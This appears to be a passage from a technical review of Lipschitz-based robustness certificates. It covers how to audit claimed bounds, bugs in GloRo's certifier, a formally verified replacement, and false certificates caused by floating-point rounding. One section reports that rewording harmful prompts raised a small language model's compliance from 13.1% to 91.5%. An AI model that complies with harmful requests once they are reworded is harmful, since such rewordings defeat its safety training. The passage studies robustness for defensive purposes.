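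Kumar and colleagues also measure a shift by the parameters of the transformation rather than by pixel differences. A colour shift has three parameters, one for the brightness of each colour channel, and they add the noise to these. The distance is the length of this three-number vector, even if the change affects every pixel. They do the same for hue, and for brightness and saturation. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy was often higher than an unprotected model's measured accuracy under random shifts of the same size. These certificates cover only the chosen transformation, and a change it cannot produce, such as blur, counts as an infinite distance.

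## Checking a claimed guarantee

A typical claim gives a Lipschitz constant and a bound that follows from it, such as "the margin's constant is 2, so no input in this set changes class if it moves less than 0.3". A reviewer who can run the network can test much of this claim with six checks, without repeating the work behind it. A claim that fails any of the first five contains an error, and one that fails the sixth has a vacuous bound.

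### Observed slopes

A claimed Lipschitz constant is false if the margin's slope between any two inputs exceeds it. Suppose someone claims a constant of 2 for the running network's margin. The margin is 1.5 at (1, 0.5) and 1 at (0.8, 0.6). These inputs are 0.224 apart, so the slope between them is 2.24 and the claim is false. Measuring only slopes below 2 would not have proved the claim, however many pairs we checked.

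The slope and the claim must refer to the same quantity. If the constant of 2 applied to the whole logit vector, a margin slope of up to 2√2 ≈ 2.83 would be consistent with it. The inputs also must not be too close together. Adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers near 10 are about 0.000001 apart, so when the input moves by 0.0000001, rounding alone can produce an apparent slope of 10.

### Preprocessing

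We should measure slopes from the raw input through the whole pipeline. If the pipeline divides inputs by 0.25, a constant computed only for the layers after that step is four times too small. Slopes then exceed the claimed constant when we measure distances between raw inputs, but not when we measure them between rescaled ones. If each colour channel has its own divisor, dividing the constant by the smallest one gives a safe bound.

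Enlarging an image from 32 × 32 to 64 × 64 by copying each pixel into a block of four also doubles the constant, because it doubles the Euclidean length of every change.

### Spectral norms

The guarantee requires upper bounds on the layers' spectral norms. Power iteration approaches each norm from below, so if the claim relies on it, rerunning it with more iterations raises the estimates and shrinks the certified radii, whereas more Gram iterations lower the estimates.

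For a network built from layers with norm 1, the reviewer should measure the norms of the saved weights. If 100 layers each have norm 1.001, the product of the norms is 1.105 and every radius is about 10% too large. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about LipNeXt, which trains in reduced precision so that maintaining its constraint takes less computation. The validity of its constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, not only on the final certification step.

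### Regions

A radius computed from a local constant must not extend beyond the region where that constant holds. For example, the network in the running example has a slope of 1 at (−0.1, 1), but this slope holds only within a distance of 0.1, so it justifies a radius of 0.1, not the false radius of 1 from dividing the margin by the slope. For a distribution shift, the inputs must stay inside the region along their whole paths, not only at the endpoints.

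### Attacks inside the radius

An attack that changes the prediction within a certified radius disproves the certificate. The reviewer should confirm that the altered input is still within the radius after any rounding to whole pixel values, and that the deployed network classifies it differently.

A successful attack often disproves the constant as well. If the margin was larger than L times the radius and fell to zero within that radius, its slope exceeded L. If the attack is consistent with L, the error is in the code that turns constants into certificates, or in rounding. A failed attack is weak evidence for the guarantee, especially if the network has masked gradients.

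### The range of the scores

A bound is vacuous unless it is smaller than the largest change that is possible anyway. If the software clips logits to between −10 and 10, a margin lies between −20 and 20 and cannot change by more than 40. A Lipschitz constant of 100 and a shift of 0.5 give a bound of 50, which is vacuous. Similarly, an error rate that starts at 5% cannot rise by more than 95 percentage points, so a bound of 95 points or more on the increase is vacuous.

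### Errors in GloRo's reference code

Code that computes a guarantee can be wrong even when the theorem behind it is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, describe three flaws in the reference code for GloRo, the training method that adds an extra class for uncertified inputs.

The power iteration has a flaw. After each round, the code divides the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹, to avoid dividing by zero. If a layer's weights are very small, the added 10⁻⁹ can exceed the length. The vector then shrinks from round to round, and the estimated norm is too low. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the code returned 9.4 × 10⁻⁶.

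To show how serious this could be, Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier with 98.45% accuracy and no protection against attacks. They repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last layer. These changes cancel, so the true constant stayed about the same, but the code's estimate became far too small. The code counted 98.42% of the 10,000 test inputs as both correctly classified and certified at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified inputs.

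The reported figures were suspicious even without an attack. The network had no robust training, yet its certified accuracy was only 0.03 percentage points below its ordinary accuracy. A robustly trained MNIST network in the same paper lost 3 points at a radius of only 0.3.

Another flaw affects ties. When computing the extra class's logit, the code leaves out every class whose logit equals the top one, instead of only the top class. If all the logits are equal, no classes remain, and the code certifies the input at any radius. The running network gives both classes a logit of zero at (−1, −0.001), so this code would certify the input at a radius of 1,000. Yet raising x2 by 0.002 makes the network predict class 2. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs, and Tobler and colleagues found them for networks trained on three image datasets. A reviewer can test for this flaw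 by giving the certifier equal logits, which it should never certify.

The remaining flaw comes from rounding. For a network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the code computed a Lipschitz constant of exactly zero and therefore certified everything.

### What the verified certifier proves

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check proofs about the code itself. Their program computes a constant for each margin and then checks whether the top class's lead over every rival exceeds that constant times the radius. They proved two properties:

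- Each computed constant is a valid upper bound for its margin.
- If the program certifies an output at a given radius, no input within that distance of the original can receive a different class.

The program uses Gram iteration and exact fractions. To keep the fractions short, it truncates the matrix entries to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error. It also rounds square roots upwards. For the network with weights near 10⁻³⁸, it returned a constant of 7.3 × 10⁻¹², which is far above the true value of 2.4 × 10⁻³⁸ but still a valid upper bound.

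The proof takes some standard mathematical facts as axioms, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It covers only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and it assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers.

These guarantees only slightly reduce the number of inputs certified. On a robustly trained MNIST network with eight hidden layers, the program certified 95.74% of test inputs at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for GloRo's code. Attacks changed the class of about 2.5% of the inputs, so no valid method could have certified more than about 97.5%. Computing the constants took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. Each certificate then took about 8 milliseconds.

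### When the network rounds its numbers

Deployed networks round almost every intermediate result, often to 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant digits. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that this rounding can make a certificate false even if the certifier is proved correct and uses exact arithmetic. Rounding can make the outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed amount however close the inputs are, so the deployed network has no useful Lipschitz constant.

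For example, suppose we add 1,000,000 to both hidden units of the running network and subtract 3,000,000 from both logits. For positive inputs, these changes cancel in exact arithmetic. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near 3,000,000 are 0.25 apart, so rounding removes most of the detail in the logits. At (0.125, 0.1875), the exact margin is 0.0625, but the network computes 0.25. Dividing 0.25 by √5 gives a radius of 0.11. The input (0.078, 0.282) is within that radius, but the network assigns it to class 2.

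Murray applied the same change to the robustly trained networks from the earlier study. Adding 1,000,000 to the last hidden layer of the MNIST network reduced its accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%. Biases do not affect the Lipschitz constants, so the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, a search found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates for Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 370 for CIFAR-10.

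The unaltered networks were much safer. Murray found false certificates for them too, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. The search over ordinary 8-bit images found none at the standard radii.

#### The correction

Murray's check uses the exact network's Lipschitz constant L and subtracts two further terms for rounding. It certifies an input x at radius ε if, for every rival class,

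computed margin at x − L·ε − E_centre − E_ball > 0.

E_centre limits the rounding error in the margin at x, and E_ball limits it at every input within distance ε. The proof has three steps for any such input y:

1. The computed margin at y is at least the exact margin at y minus E_ball.
2. The exact margin at y is at least the exact margin at x minus L·ε.
3. The exact margin at x is at least the computed margin at x minus E_centre.

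L can be a global constant or a local one that holds throughout the ball. In our example, rounding can change the margin by up to 0.31 at each input. The two terms therefore add up to about 0.62, more than the computed margin of 0.25, so the check correctly leaves the input uncertified.

For larger networks, Murray tracks the greatest possible length of each layer's output and the greatest possible rounding error so far. Each layer multiplies that error by slightly more than the layer's spectral norm, then adds new error in proportion to the length of its input and, roughly, the number of terms in each sum. The method also checks that no number becomes too large to store.

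#### The cost

The rounding terms reduce the share of inputs that the method can certify. If the network can also run in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment, measuring the difference between the two runs gives smaller error terms and recovers part of the loss. The table shows the share of test inputs certified, whether or not the network classified them correctly. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset, and EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits:

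| Dataset | Radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes from rounding terms that are much larger relative to L·ε than on EMNIST. Rounding error grows with the Euclidean norm of the input, which is nearly three times as large for CIFAR-10 images as for EMNIST images. The certified radius for CIFAR-10 is also less than half that for EMNIST. Network size does not explain the loss, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture and loses only 1.2 points.

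The new check rejected every false certificate Murray had found, and it certified nothing at the standard radii on the altered networks. It takes milliseconds per input. Murray also ran Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic with a bound on its rounding error, which cut the time to compute the CIFAR-10 network's norms from many hours to 19.5 seconds.

ERAN, an older verifier that can account for rounding, lost much more on most of the networks. On CIFAR-10, the share of images both verified and correctly classified fell from 41.3% to 3.0% for ERAN, and from 36.0% to 27.5% for Murray's method with 64-bit measurements. The comparison favoured ERAN because it had to cover a smaller set of disturbances and did not count all of its rounding error.

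The method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, and Murray's implementation handles only fully connected ReLU networks. The proof assumes the hardware rounds each operation separately, but some graphics chips combine several operations before rounding. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the Python program that issues the certificates has no such proof. A reviewer should ask which number format and runtime the deployed network uses, and whether the guarantee covers them.

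### Constants that nobody has estimated

Some papers prove a bound by assuming that a Lipschitz constant exists, without giving its value. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, do this openly. They fine-tuned a language model to refuse more harmful requests, using a method that keeps pulling the weights back towards their starting values. The unsafe rate is the share of responses to harmful requests that a judge model labels unsafe. Their theoretical analysis bounds its change by

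L × (distance the weights have moved).

They also assume that no update direction is longer than some number Γ. With their settings, the weights then move at most about 0.053·Γ over the 150 updates that produced the tested version. They estimate neither L nor Γ, and they describe the result as "not a safety certificate". The bound limits improvement as much as deterioration. The measured fall in the unsafe rate, from 15.4% to 9.9%, is a separate experimental result.

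The bound rules out some increase in the unsafe rate only if L is below about 0.0016. Each update direction is a weighted average of 30 random perturbations to about 3 billion weights, and the paper's formula implies a length of about 10,000. With that length, the weights could move a distance of up to about 540. The unsafe rate started at 15.4%, so it could rise by at most 84.6 percentage points, and dividing 0.846 by 540 gives the limit on L. Nobody knows whether L is that small. If the model always chooses the most probable next token, L may not exist, because the response can change abruptly when two logits cross.

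Dividing the 5.5-point fall by the distance between the weights before and after training would give an observed slope, which is an estimated lower limit on L. Latif and colleagues could not measure this distance because the released files did not include the trained weights.

#### Weights and inputs

This constant describes changes to the weights with the input distribution fixed. It is not interchangeable with the constants in earlier sections, which describe changes to the input with the weights fixed. If we replace the weight 2 in the running network's W1 with w, the margin for positive inputs is w·x1 − x2. The margin's slope with respect to w is x1, which is 1 at (1, 0.5) and 100 at (100, 0.5). When w = 2, the margin's slope with respect to the input is √5 at both points.

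A bound based on weight changes does not limit how much a model's behavior can change when a prompt is reworded. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on a set of harmful requests. It complied with 13.1% of the requests in their original wording and 91.5% after the most effective of 20 kinds of rewording. The model's weights had not changed, so a bound based on weight changes would be zero.

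Lipschitz constants with respect to the weights can be known in advance if the architecture controls them. Brau and colleagues describe work by Béthune and others that limits a network's sensitivity to its parameters layer by layer, before any training data is used. Béthune and others use this limit to set the amount of noise in differentially private training, which hides the influence of any single training example.

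### A reporting template

A claim is much easier to check if it states the following eight items. The example uses the running network. If the constant or the shift is only an estimate, the bound is an estimate too.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Logit vector, margin, probability or loss | Margin of class 1 over class 2 |
| Norm | How to measure distances between inputs | Euclidean |
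| Space | Raw inputs, rescaled inputs, embeddings, features or weights | Raw inputs x1 and x2 |
| Region | Where the constant holds | All inputs |
| Method | How the constant was obtained, and its value | LipSDP with one multiplier per hidden unit; L = 2.24 |
| Direction of error | Upper bound, lower bound or estimate, and whether it covers rounding | Upper bound in exact arithmetic; rounding in the network not covered |
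| Shift measure | Type of distance, its value and its source | W1(P, Q) at most 0.1, from a sensor specification |
| Resulting bound | The limit and any extra assumptions | Mean margin changes by at most 0.224; the share of inputs with a margin of zero or less rises by at most 21.2 percentage points if the density of the old margins is at most 0.1 |
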